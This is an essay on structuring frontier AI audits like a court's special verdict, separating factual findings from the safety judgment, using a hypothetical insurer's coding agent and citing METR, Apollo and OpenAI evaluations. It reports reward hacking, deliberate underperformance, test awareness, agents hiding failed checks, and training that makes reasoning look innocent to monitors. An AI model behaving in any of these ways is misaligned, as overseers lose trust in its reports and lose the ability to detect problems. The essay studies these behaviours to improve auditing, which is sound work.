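# Using the special verdict to separate factual findings from the safety judgment in AI audits

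## What a special verdict is and how it maps onto an AI audit

A special verdict is a jury's written findings on the questions of fact in a case, from which the court draws the legal conclusion. In the more familiar general verdict, the jury announces only who wins, or whether the defendant is guilty. The special verdict dates back to medieval England, and federal judges in the United States can still ask for one in civil trials.

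Auditors of advanced AI models face a similar choice. An auditor can announce that a model is acceptably safe, leaving readers to accept or reject the whole conclusion. Or the auditor can publish answers to factual questions (did the safeguards stop the test attacks? did the developer run the tests it described?), and someone can draw a conclusion about safety from those answers in a separate step. The second kind of audit would work like a special verdict. No published proposal seems to have applied the special verdict to AI audits, so this is an analogy rather than a description of what auditors now do.

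The analogy leaves open how such an audit would work in practice, from writing the questions to making the final judgment about safety, and whether anyone can keep the factual findings separate from that judgment. An auditor who already thinks a model is dangerous may let that belief influence the factual answers, and the wording of some questions may assume a view about how much risk is acceptable.

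### Three forms of verdict

Suppose a cyclist sues a driver after a collision at a junction. Under a general verdict, the jury announces only that the cyclist wins and the driver owes $40,000. To reach that verdict, according to Lipscomb (1940) in *Special Verdicts Under the Federal Rules*, the jurors had to understand the law as the judge explained it, work out the true facts from conflicting testimony, and apply the law to those facts. Lipscomb thought this was unreasonable to ask of anyone. He quoted the legal scholar Edson Sunderland, who called the general verdict a compound "incapable of being broken up into its constituent parts".

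Jurors who return a general verdict may have got the colour of the traffic light wrong, misunderstood what counts as negligence, or got both right and made a mistake in applying one to the other. The verdict they announce is the same in each case, and courts do not let them explain it afterwards. Sunderland suspected that the general verdict appeals to people partly because it hides the jury's mistakes and lets everyone feel more certain than any trial can justify. A bare statement that an AI model is safe appeals for much the same reasons.

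With a special verdict, the same jurors would not say who wins. They would instead answer questions such as whether the light was red when the driver entered the junction, how fast the car was going, and whether the collision broke the cyclist's arm. The judge would then apply the law of negligence to their answers and enter judgment. If an appeal court later decided that the judge had misread the law, it could often apply the right rule to the same answers without a new trial.

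Rule 49(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a US federal judge require the jury to return only a special verdict, meaning "a special written finding on each issue of fact". The judge can send the jury written questions that take a yes, a no or another brief answer, draft the findings that the evidence might support, or use any other method the judge considers appropriate. The judge must also explain enough for the jurors to make each finding, and the rule has a default for issues the jury was not asked to decide. The present wording dates from 2007, when a committee restyled the civil rules without meaning to change their substance.

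Rule 49(b) covers a hybrid, the general verdict with written questions. The jurors announce who wins and also answer questions on one or more issues of fact. If the answers are consistent with the verdict, the judge must approve judgment accordingly; if they conflict, the rule provides remedies. Lipscomb warned against confusing this hybrid with a special verdict. Its questions only check the general verdict on a few vital points. The jurors still do all three jobs, and they write their answers knowing which side they have picked.

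The judge chooses among these forms, and neither party can insist on a special verdict. Texas, by contrast, made the special form compulsory on request by statute in 1913. According to Lipscomb, hardly any trials there used it before the statute, and practically every trial did afterward. This is probably a reason to doubt that AI developers and auditors will adopt a more revealing format voluntarily.

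The special verdict began as protection for jurors. Early English juries decided law as well as fact, and a losing litigant could bring an attaint, in which a larger jury reviewed the verdict. If the larger jury found it false, the original jurors could lose their goods and their liberty and have their houses torn down. In 1285, the Statute of Westminster II barred judges in certain land disputes from forcing jurors to say whether the facts amounted to a wrongful dispossession, as long as the jurors told the truth about what had happened and asked the judges for help. Jurors who chose to state the legal conclusion anyway did so at their own risk.

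William Blackstone gave the best-known description of the special verdict in the third volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1768). The jurors "state the naked facts", as they find them proved, and "pray the advice of the court thereon". The English judge Michael Foster made the same division for homicide, in a passage preserved in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 1*. The jury decides whether the facts that a killer offers as an excuse are true, and the court decides whether those facts, if true, excuse the killing. Foster added that juries were commonly advised to return a special verdict in cases of real doubt.

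The old special verdict was a long narrative. The modern version, as Lipscomb notes, is usually a list of short answers to specific questions. An auditor would want to copy the modern version, though the most instructive example is a narrative.

### The lifeboat case

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in a storm 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Its crew of four took to an open boat: Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks, and seventeen-year-old Richard Parker. On 25 July Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, killed Parker, and the three men ate his body to survive until a passing vessel rescued them four days later. Dudley and Stephens stood trial for murder at Exeter that November and argued that necessity justified the killing.

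The law report, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, gives the jury's special verdict in full. The men had two one-pound tins of turnips and no water except what rain they could catch in their capes. They caught a small turtle on the fourth day. By the twentieth day they had eaten nothing for eight days. Dudley had proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused, nobody asked Parker, the boy, and none were drawn. Parker was lying helpless in the bottom of the boat, weak from hunger and from drinking sea water, and he never agreed to die. The jurors found that the men would probably have died before the rescue if they had not fed on his body, and that Parker, being weaker, would likely have died before them.

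Several of these findings help the defence a good deal. The jurors accepted that no sail was in sight, that the men had no "reasonable prospect of relief", and that there was "no appreciable chance of saving life except by killing some one". But they also made a finding that weakens the defence, that assuming it was necessary to kill somebody, it was no more necessary to kill the boy than any of the three men.

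The jurors then left the court to decide whether all of this amounted to murder, saying that they "are ignorant, and pray the advice of the Court". If the court held that it was murder, their verdict was that the two men were guilty.

Five judges heard the argument in the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, gave their judgment. He remarked on "the cold precision of a special verdict" and accepted that the prisoners had faced a terrible temptation. But the judges held unanimously that the law had never called such temptation necessity, so the facts in the verdict gave no legal justification for the killing. Coleridge also asked who would judge such a necessity, and by what measure anyone could compare the value of lives. The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown then commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

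Someone can accept all of the jury's findings and still think the judges got this wrong. A lawyer who believed in a necessity defence, for example, could acquit on those facts. Counsel for the Crown and counsel for the prisoners argued from the same findings to opposite conclusions because they disagreed about the rule.

Written findings also let a reader see when a judge drifts from them. Coleridge observed that the men "might possibly have been picked up next day by a passing ship", in which case the killing would have been pointless. The jury had found no reasonable prospect of rescue. A bare possibility doesn't quite contradict that finding, but mentioning it shifts the emphasis. A reader can see the shift by comparing the two texts, which would be impossible if the jury had simply said "guilty".

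The separation was less clean than it looks, because the jurors did not write their verdict. The law report records only that they returned it at the suggestion of the trial judge, Baron Huddleston. According to later accounts, Huddleston drafted the text the night before, read it aloud paragraph by paragraph, and treated silence as agreement. When the jurors tried to add some facts, he told them that his draft already covered the point. He later altered the record to describe the yacht as a registered British vessel, because he had realised that the court's jurisdiction might depend on it. The Crown agreed to strike this out when the defence objected. Defence counsel also complained that nobody had put the closing formula to the jury, but the court called that a matter of "the purest form".

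Huddleston then sat as one of the five judges who decided what the facts amounted to. By the same accounts, he had wanted a murder conviction from the start. The jurors may not have known whether the killing was murder, but the man who drafted their findings, got them to agree and shared in the judgment already had a settled view. The form of a special verdict does not guarantee that anyone found the facts independently of the conclusion.

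### What a frontier AI audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the fullest account of the kind of audit that might borrow the form of a special verdict. Its authors come from more than twenty organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models, though not every author endorses every claim. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

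The auditors they have in mind are private organisations, some for profit and some not, with no commercial or political ties that could sway them. Where one organisation lacks the expertise, several could form a consortium. These auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system itself
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model
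- harms that emerge socially, such as addiction to AI

Auditors would examine the whole company, not just a model, because a model can do harm inside the company even if the company never releases it.

Auditors need a lot of access to do this. Brundage and colleagues would have them interview staff and, depending on the audit's scope, examine model internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of how the company makes safety decisions. A few auditors might go to the company's premises to see the most sensitive material, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

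The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to express how much an outsider can rely on an audit's result. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could they rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at level 1, recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and says that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So for the foreseeable future, some of the answers in any audit will be attested findings, which rest on the developer's word without verification by the auditor, and a reader needs to know which ones they are.

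At the end, the auditor writes a report with a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, get the full text. The public may get a summary or a redacted version.

The audit that Brundage and colleagues describe includes all three of Lipscomb's jobs. Verifying a developer's claims is fact-finding, and evaluating its practices against standards means understanding a rule and applying it. They assign all three jobs to one auditor, much as a general verdict leaves all three to one jury. Their auditor has to give reasons, which a jury does not, so the result would be far less opaque than Sunderland's compound. Still, reasons written to support a conclusion differ from the answers in a special verdict, which stand without one.

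The paper seems to assume that there is a line between facts and conclusions. It recommends that companies get structured opportunities to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. That would be much easier to police if the report put the facts and the conclusions in separate sections.

### Matching the roles

In the audit version of a special verdict, a finding is the recorded answer to one factual question, with its evidence and uncertainty. The safety judgment is the overall conclusion about whether the risk from a model or developer is acceptable. The standard is the test of acceptable risk that connects the findings to the judgment.

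| In court | In an AI audit | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | Auditor, who records the findings | Poor: the auditor also gathers the evidence |
| Judge | Whoever draws the safety judgment | Poor: no court stands above the auditor |
| Written questions | Factual questions about the model and its developer | Good, if others can check each answer |
| Legal standard | Standard of acceptable risk | Partial: several standards may compete |
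| Judgment | Safety judgment | Partial: the facts behind it keep changing |

The special verdict's written questions carry over best to an AI audit. A question is separately checkable if a second party could answer it from the test records without knowing or sharing the auditor's view of the model's safety. An example is "Did five testers, given forty hours, get past the safeguards against cyberattack requests?" The question "Is the model safe from misuse?" would be useless here, because nobody could answer it without first deciding how much misuse is tolerable.

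The auditor matches the jury less well. Modern jurors hear evidence brought by two opposing sides. An auditor designs the tests and decides what to look for and when to stop looking, and these choices shape the findings before the auditor has answered any questions. The medieval jury is a closer parallel because, according to Lipscomb, early jurors brought their own information about the facts into the courtroom.

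A court can order a reluctant party to produce documents, but an AI auditor mostly sees what the developer has agreed to show, under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. Splitting the report into questions and answers does not fix this, but it might make the gaps easier to see. An auditor can answer a written question with "the developer did not provide these records", whereas an overall conclusion can omit the missing records entirely.

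The most serious difference is probably that AI audits have no equivalent of the judge. A judge applies law that others have made, and higher courts can correct the result. A regulator, the developer's board, or the auditor in a separate step could make the safety judgment in an AI audit, and people disagree about who should. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body would hold auditors to professional standards and could revoke their accreditation, but it would not decide whether a particular model is safe.

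An audit's findings should be easier to check than a jury's, which are meant to be close to final. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution bars federal courts from re-examining facts that a jury has tried, except as the common law allows, and jurors attach no evidence or reasoning to their answers. Other people need to be able to test an audit's findings one at a time. The special verdict supplies only the separation between facts and conclusion, so the auditor has to make this testing possible by attaching evidence to each answer.

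The last difference is that the facts in an AI audit can change. Nothing about the lifeboat could change after the rescue, but developers adjust their models all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions fail. Separate answers suit this rather well. If a developer rewrites the safeguards, the answer about the safeguards lapses, while the answer about who can copy the model's files may still stand. Whoever based the safety judgment on both answers would have to make it again.

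## Writing the factual questions

A company that commissions an audit usually wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy. Answering that requires a safety judgment, but most of the reasons people give when they argue about a model's safety are factual claims. A question-writer can start with those claims.

Suppose forty programmers at an insurance company spent March trying out a coding agent, an AI model that writes and changes software with little supervision. The company now wants to know whether to give the agent to all nine hundred of its programmers. The question-writer first defines "deploy" for this case. Nobody outside the company will use the agent, so the audit can skip what strangers might ask it to do. The agent will be able to change the systems that pay claims, so its mistakes could be expensive.

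Next, the question-writer talks to people who disagree about the rollout. A manager who favours it says the agent does good work and admits when it fails, and that the security team would notice anything odd. A sceptical colleague replies that the auditor may have tested a different version from the one in use, that the agent may behave better when it recognises a test, and that the developer may have trained it to make its reasoning look innocent.

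That makes six disputed claims. Checking records or running tests could settle each one, or at least make progress on it. Neither person has said how many hidden failures a month the insurer should tolerate. That limit is part of the standard, so the question-writer leaves it out.

The remaining task is to turn the six claims into questions. Most first drafts of these questions are too broad. Each one needs to be narrow enough that the manager and the sceptic would give the same answer after seeing the same evidence.

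### What a good question needs

A question should name a version of the model and a period of time. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reported that the testing organisation SecureBio had given two versions of the model the same multi-step biology tasks. The version with safeguards refused every prompt. A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse such requests, substantially outperformed experienced humans. The correct answer to "Can GPT-5 help with these tasks?" therefore depends on which version is meant.

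The terms also need definitions, even the names of tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two sets of results on a virology test for OpenAI's o1 and its newer model, o3. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The answer to whether o3 beat o1 on "the virology test" could be yes or no, depending on which version the auditor had in mind.

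The question should also state what kind of evidence counts and how much effort went into getting it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated cyberattacks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million tokens (chunks of text) to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. An auditor with the smaller budget would have reported an accurate result that understated what the models could do.

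The permitted answers should be few and short, and "not established" should always be one of them. In November 2025, METR considered whether OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had deliberately underperformed on its tests. It found no direct evidence that the model had, but added that it might not have found any even if the model was doing so. An auditor in that position who has to choose between yes and no will probably write "no", and readers will think the auditor established that the model did not deliberately underperform, when the auditor only failed to find evidence that it did.

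Finally, no word in the question should presuppose the safety judgment. "Adequate", "robust", "concerning" and "significant" are common examples of words that do, since whether they apply depends on the standard. Words such as "cheating" are harder to remove because they both describe behavior and condemn it.

Vague wording causes nearly as much trouble as loaded wording. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They rejected questions like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" because almost any sentence about the test would justify a yes. They preferred to ask whether a report describes the question-writers' experience in the field, or states whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

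### Six questions about a coding agent

For the insurer's agent, the question-writer might end up with this list. "Not established" is a permitted answer to every question.

| Subject | Question | Evidence | Other permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Did build 4.2, as the auditor tested it from 2 to 20 March, have the same weights, instructions and safeguards as the agent in the insurer's pilot on 31 March? | Digital fingerprints of the files, and settings from both systems | Same; different, with a list |
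| Success rate | What share of the 200 repair tasks in the annex did build 4.2 complete, with one attempt and two hours per task? | The auditor's test runs and the scoring rules in the annex | A percentage, with its margin of error |
| Concealed failures | In how many of 300 randomly chosen pilot transcripts did the agent report a task as finished after a check had failed, without mentioning the failure? | The transcripts, and separate notes from two readers | A number out of 300 |
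| Training on reasoning | At any stage of training build 4.2, did the developer reward or penalise the model for what its visible reasoning contained? | Training records or, failing that, a signed statement from the developer | Yes; no |
| Logging | Of the commands that the agent ran on the insurer's systems from 1 to 31 March, what share appears in the security team's log? | The log and the servers' own records | A percentage |
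| Awareness of tests | In what share of the 200 test runs did the agent write that it was, or might be, in a test? | The agent's visible reasoning and messages from every run | A percentage |

METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest why the version question matters. METR got an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second one was final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally run its tests again. A report that named only "GPT-5.1-Codex-Max" could have mixed results from all of these versions.

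The annex must define what counts as completing a task. Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. The insurer's auditor could give both figures and let readers choose, as long as the annex defines each.

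The answer to the question about concealed failures depends on the written definition and on who applies it. When METR used an automated monitor to look for reward hacking in 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs, the monitor flagged 27, and human readers confirmed 14 of those, so "27 flagged" and "14 confirmed" can both be true answers. The definition also has to say what counts as mentioning a failure. If the agent mentions a failure only in the ninth paragraph of its message, a strict reading of the table would not count it as concealed.

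The question about training matters because many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or automated monitors can read it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write cleaner reasoning without changing its behaviour, and the auditor would then learn much less from reading it. An outsider can rarely check what happened in training, so the answer will often be an attested finding, and the report should label it as one.

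To work out what share of commands reached the log, the auditor needs a count of commands from another source, because the missing ones don't appear in the log. The table therefore requires the servers' own records. If those don't exist, the answer is "not established", however complete the log appears.

The last question concerns what the agent wrote, since nobody can directly observe how it understood the situation. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when told, in effect, that high scores might lead to retraining or a blocked release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model was aware of an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. A low figure on the insurer's list would be only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing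 that it has.

A bad first draft of the question might have been "Did the insurer keep adequate logs of the agent's work?" Suppose 91% of the agent's commands were logged. An auditor who fears the agent would want every command logged and would answer no, while a more relaxed auditor would answer yes. Readers would think the auditors disagreed about the logs, when they only disagreed about what the insurer needs. The draft also leaves out the dates, and "work" could mean commands or finished tasks. The version in the table fixes all of this by asking for the percentage.

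The second draft, "Did the developer confirm that it put no harmful pressure on the model's reasoning during training?", has less obvious problems. The true answer is yes if the developer sent an email saying so, whatever it did in training. The word "harmful" also lets the developer decide which kinds of pressure it needs to disclose. The version in the table is about what the developer did, and the label "attested" shows readers whose word they are taking.

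### How finely to divide

The insurer's auditor could have asked six hundred questions instead of six. Lawyers have useful terms for deciding where to stop. An evidentiary fact is a detail from which someone infers something else, such as the length of the skid marks at the junction where a car hit a cyclist. An ultimate fact is one that the legal rule depends on, such as whether the driver went through a red light. A mixed question applies the legal standard to the facts, such as whether the driver took reasonable care.

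The boundaries between evidentiary facts, ultimate facts and mixed questions are blurry, and lawyers have long argued about them. "The driver negligently hit the cyclist" reads like a description of an event, but "negligently" is a legal conclusion. Still, the terms fit an audit fairly well. A line in the server records is an evidentiary fact, and the share of commands in the log is an ultimate fact. Whether the insurer could supervise the agent well enough is a mixed question.

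A question-writer should mostly ask for ultimate facts and have the auditor list the supporting evidentiary facts under each answer. Questions as detailed as "Did a check fail at 10:42 in transcript 114?" would produce thousands of answers, too many for anyone to weigh, and an embarrassing one would be easy to lose among them. Mixed questions would require the auditor to make the safety judgment in order to answer, leaving no separate findings to check.

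A written definition can sometimes turn a mixed question into a factual one. For example, "Was the agent honest about its failures?" became a count of transcripts that fit a description. But the description may miss cases that people care about, like the failure in the ninth paragraph.

In court, the law determines which facts are ultimate, but an audit may face several standards at once. One insurer might accept the agent only if 95% of its commands reach the log, while another might ignore logs but require that the agent never conceal a failure. The auditor's questions have to cover both subjects, so the standards have some influence on which questions are asked, even if they don't affect the answers. This seems unavoidable, and harmless enough if the question-writer consults people who hold different standards.

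A question may need splitting if different evidence would settle its two halves, or if someone could care about one half and not the other. The question about training on reasoning probably needs splitting, because different records would show whether a developer scored the reasoning directly and whether it influenced the reasoning in other ways. A developer might do only the latter, for example by training the model on text from another model whose reasoning was scored.

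### Being led to a verdict step by step

Splitting can also go wrong in a way unrelated to length. During the Vietnam War, the US government prosecuted the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and several others for conspiring to encourage resistance to the military draft. The trial judge asked the jury for a general verdict and added ten yes-or-no questions, which he wrote without consulting the defendants. The first was whether they had "unlawfully, knowingly and wilfully conspired to counsel" men to refuse service. The second replaced "counsel" with "aid", and the third replaced it with "abet". The judge then repeated these three versions for each of two kinds of draft papers and ended with a question about hindering the draft system.

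The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1969) set aside the convictions in *United States v. Spock*. It ordered acquittals for Spock and one other defendant because the evidence against them was too weak, and a new trial for the remaining two because of the questions the trial judge had put to the jury. The appeals court saw "no easier way to reach, and perhaps force, a verdict of guilty" than to go step by step. A juror who would have resisted convicting if asked only for an overall verdict might be led by the judge's framing of the questions to give one unfavourable answer after another, until no other verdict seemed possible.

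The government replied that the jurors were supposed to answer the questions only after finding someone guilty. The court doubted that the jurors would keep to this order, because those in doubt would naturally look to the questions for help, especially since the trial judge had told them that the questions would "help to inform" them about the issues.

Much of the court's reasoning doesn't apply to audits. A criminal jury in the United States can acquit against the evidence, and the judges in *Spock* wanted to protect that power because they saw the jury as the conscience of the community. They had no such worry about civil trials, where they called written questions "an everyday occurrence". An auditor's findings should follow the evidence, so an audit has no such power to protect. Even in criminal cases, courts have not always overturned convictions because of such questions. In *Heald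 v. Mullaney*, the same appeals court held that special questions in a Maine trial, though an error under that state's procedure, had not made the trial fundamentally unfair. In *United States v. Desmond* (1982), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit said that courts do not favour such questions in criminal trials, but it let the conviction stand.

The worry about who frames the questions does carry over. Suppose the agent's developer drafted the list for the insurer:

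- Did the agent refuse all fifty of the auditor's requests to delete the claims database?
- Did it complete more of the annex tasks than the previous build?
- Did the developer review every incident that the insurer's programmers reported in March?

With dates and versions filled in, each of these questions would pass all the tests of a good question and might get a truthful yes. After ten of them, a reader would feel rather unreasonable for objecting. But nobody has asked how many incidents the programmers failed to report, or whether the agent would delete the database without a request. The tests can't catch a slanted list because they apply to one question at a time.

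The slant here is toward acquittal, whereas the *Spock* court feared a slant toward conviction. A hostile auditor could produce that too, by asking about concealed failures in six slightly different ways so that one fault looks like six. The trial judge's use of "counsel", "aid" and "abet" in *Spock* was somewhat similar. The appeals court mentioned that jurors might struggle to tell these terms apart, but it didn't base its decision on that.

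The obvious protection is to have someone other than the developer write the list, but the developer should still be able to suggest questions, because it knows the system best and its suggestions will often be the most useful. The auditor could accept suggestions from both the developer and the sceptics, note in the report who proposed each question and which proposals the auditor rejected, and finalize the list before anyone sees a result. It would also help to word some questions so that a yes is bad news.

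### Questions nobody asked

None of the six questions about the coding agent covers whether it sent policyholders' medical records outside the company, because the manager and the sceptic didn't think of it. Somebody has to decide what to conclude from the omission.

Under Rule 49(a)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a party who wants the jury to decide an issue that the judge has left out must demand it before the jury retires. Otherwise the party gives up the right to a jury's answer on that issue, and the judge may decide it. If the judge makes no finding either, the law treats the judge as having made one "consistent with its judgment on the special verdict". So if nobody asks whether the cyclist's lights were on, and the judge enters judgment for the cyclist without mentioning them, the judge is presumed to have made whatever finding about the lights supports that judgment.

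Massachusetts once did the opposite. In *Fitzgerald v. Young* (1916), described in the notes to the Massachusetts Court System's *Civil Procedure Rule 49*, the judge left a material issue out of the questions. The jury's answers favored the defendant, and the judge directed a verdict for the defendant. The state's highest court held that the plaintiff still had a right to a jury's decision on the missing issue, even though the plaintiff objected only after the judge had directed the verdict. The state gave up this approach when it adopted the federal wording in the 1970s.

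The federal rule makes sense for a trial, because both sides have lawyers who could have demanded the missing question, and a lawsuit has to end. But nobody represents the insurer's policyholders when an auditor settles the list of questions, and many of them will never hear of the audit. The developer knows most about what is missing and often benefits when nobody asks about it. If audits copied the federal default, any facts missing from the findings would be presumed to support a favourable safety judgment.

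An audit should therefore adopt something closer to the old Massachusetts default. The report should mark an omitted question as "not asked", and whoever makes the safety judgment should treat it as open. "Not asked" differs from "not established", which means that the auditor looked and couldn't tell. Until the testing ends, customers, regulators and outside experts should be able to demand that the auditor add a question. Later demands should still have some effect, because an audit's findings are never as final as a jury's.

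The auditor needs to list only the questions that somebody requested and those on which a standard in actual use depends. Without this limit, this default would let anyone block any deployment by thinking of another question.

METR already does a version of this. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed subjects it had not assessed, including the model's alignment, potential for misuse, and powers of persuasion. It also explained why it had dropped most of its coverage of sabotage by an AI model inside the developer's own company, a subject in its GPT-5 evaluation. METR found the subject's boundaries hard to draw and thought it might need to work much more closely with the developer.

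### Two lists already in use

METR's "assurance checklist", introduced in 2025 for its evaluation of GPT-5, is probably the closest thing to a written list of questions from an auditor to a developer. Testing alone couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained the model in a way that made the tests misleading, so METR put questions to OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were sound.

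The public can see only a summary. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the redactions from its GPT-5 report included the checklist's specific language, though he added that no redaction affected the conclusions. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI published three assumptions that METR considered important, with examples of OpenAI's assertions in support:

- OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make it hide relevant information or otherwise mislead METR. In support, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that there was no "direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
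- There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to underperform on purpose or sabotage research. OpenAI stated that the capabilities METR measured fitted the trend from increases in computing power, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- METR's results matched what OpenAI's own researchers had seen. OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

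These assertions are useful, and METR chose the subjects, which addresses part of the concern in *Spock*. But several are weak as findings. "Direct" leaves room for indirect pressure, and "drastically" has no number attached. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had a "particular reason" to expect something, and the comparison with what METR "would assume" depends on assumptions that the summary doesn't give. Every published assertion is also reassuring, perhaps only because METR was listing things it needed to be true. The question "Which techniques do you know of that would raise our scores, and by how much?" would have been harder to answer with a simple no.

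The next version moved a little in that direction. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported OpenAI's assertion that it had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically. METR also added two assumptions, for five in all. One was that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI. The other was that METR's assumptions for its forecast were reasonable. The published response to the second is only that OpenAI "shared confidential information" about the forecast assumptions, which doesn't answer whether they were reasonable. The assertion about monitoring also refers to the reasoning of GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This may be left over from the earlier list, but a rule about naming the version would catch such a slip.

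METR said that it had not verified any of these assertions and had assumed they were true. They are all attested findings. By June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was supplying updated answers on key claims from a newer questionnaire that METR had written for its pilot Frontier Risk Report.

STREAM is much more public and precise, but it covers a narrower subject. McCaslin and colleagues wrote its 28 criteria, in six groups, with feedback from 23 experts. The groups range from the threat a test is meant to help assess, through how the test is built and how testers draw out the model's abilities, to how the results are interpreted. Graders mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For example, a report earns partial credit on the test size criterion if it gives the number of questions the model faced. If the developer used only part of a longer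 test, full credit also requires the original number of questions and an explanation of how the developer chose the subset.

STREAM gives a report no credit for information it leaves out, even if the developer or the test's creators published it elsewhere. However, developers may withhold dangerous details if they say they have shared them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them. A standard for audits could borrow both rules with little change.

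STREAM's criteria all apply to the report, not the model, so a report can score well while describing terrible tests, as long as it gives readers enough information to see that they are terrible. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. Because the grades convert into points (1, 0.5 and 0), some readers will probably add them up and use the total to judge safety anyway.

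Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Sixteen were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. Individual tests did worse. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The developers weren't trying to satisfy STREAM, since all three reports came out before it did. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed over time.

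No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from its tests or full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. None specified concretely what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. This last omission matters most for a special verdict, because it leaves the reader unable to tell whether the developer's conclusion depended on the results.

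Even though these questions mostly ask whether a document contains a piece of information, reviewers can disagree about the answers. McCaslin and colleagues had five people try a draft on two reports and then clarified the wording, hoping that independent reviewers would usually agree. Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgment unavoidable. Two of them graded most of the tests separately, all three met to settle the differences, and in a few cases they had to vote. All three had also helped to write STREAM, so reviewers who are new to it would probably disagree more often.

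## Establishing each answer and repairing contradictions

Suppose the insurer's auditor answers the logging question with "91%". The head of the insurer's security team thinks this is too low, and the sceptical colleague suspects it is too high. Neither can check a bare percentage, so the auditor has to write down enough for both of them to repeat the work and find any mistake.

### What to record with each answer

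A complete finding on the logging question might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer | 91.0% |
| Procedure | The auditor matched every command in the servers' own records for 1 to 31 March against the security team's log, by machine, time and text |
| Evidence | 48,200 commands in the servers' records and 43,862 matches in the log, with copies of both files |
| Uncertainty | Two servers had slow clocks, so up to 300 of the missing commands may be in the log under the wrong time; the true share could be as high as 91.6% |
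| Who could repeat the check | The insurer's security team, or any auditor who receives the two files |
| Status | Verified |

The head of security can now argue about the clocks, which is much more useful than arguing about whether the auditor is competent.

Findings from tests of the model need a longer entry for the procedure. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the tools and software around the model, the number of attempts, the time and computing budget, and the methods they used to get its best performance. Evaluators should also say how they checked for misleading results. For example, the model may have refused some tasks or seen the answers in training, and some tasks may be impossible because a file is missing. If the coding agent completes 124 of the 200 repair tasks, the answer is 62%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If nine of the failures were tasks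 that nobody could have completed, the auditor would have to find that by checking the tasks, because the margin of error doesn't account for it.

Brundage and colleagues want another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access to be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions, except where a technique is unique to one auditor. The entry on who could repeat the check shows how far a finding meets this standard. Many people could repeat the count of the log, but perhaps only three or four could re-examine the training records, and nobody could do either if the insurer deletes its server records after 90 days and the auditor kept no copy.

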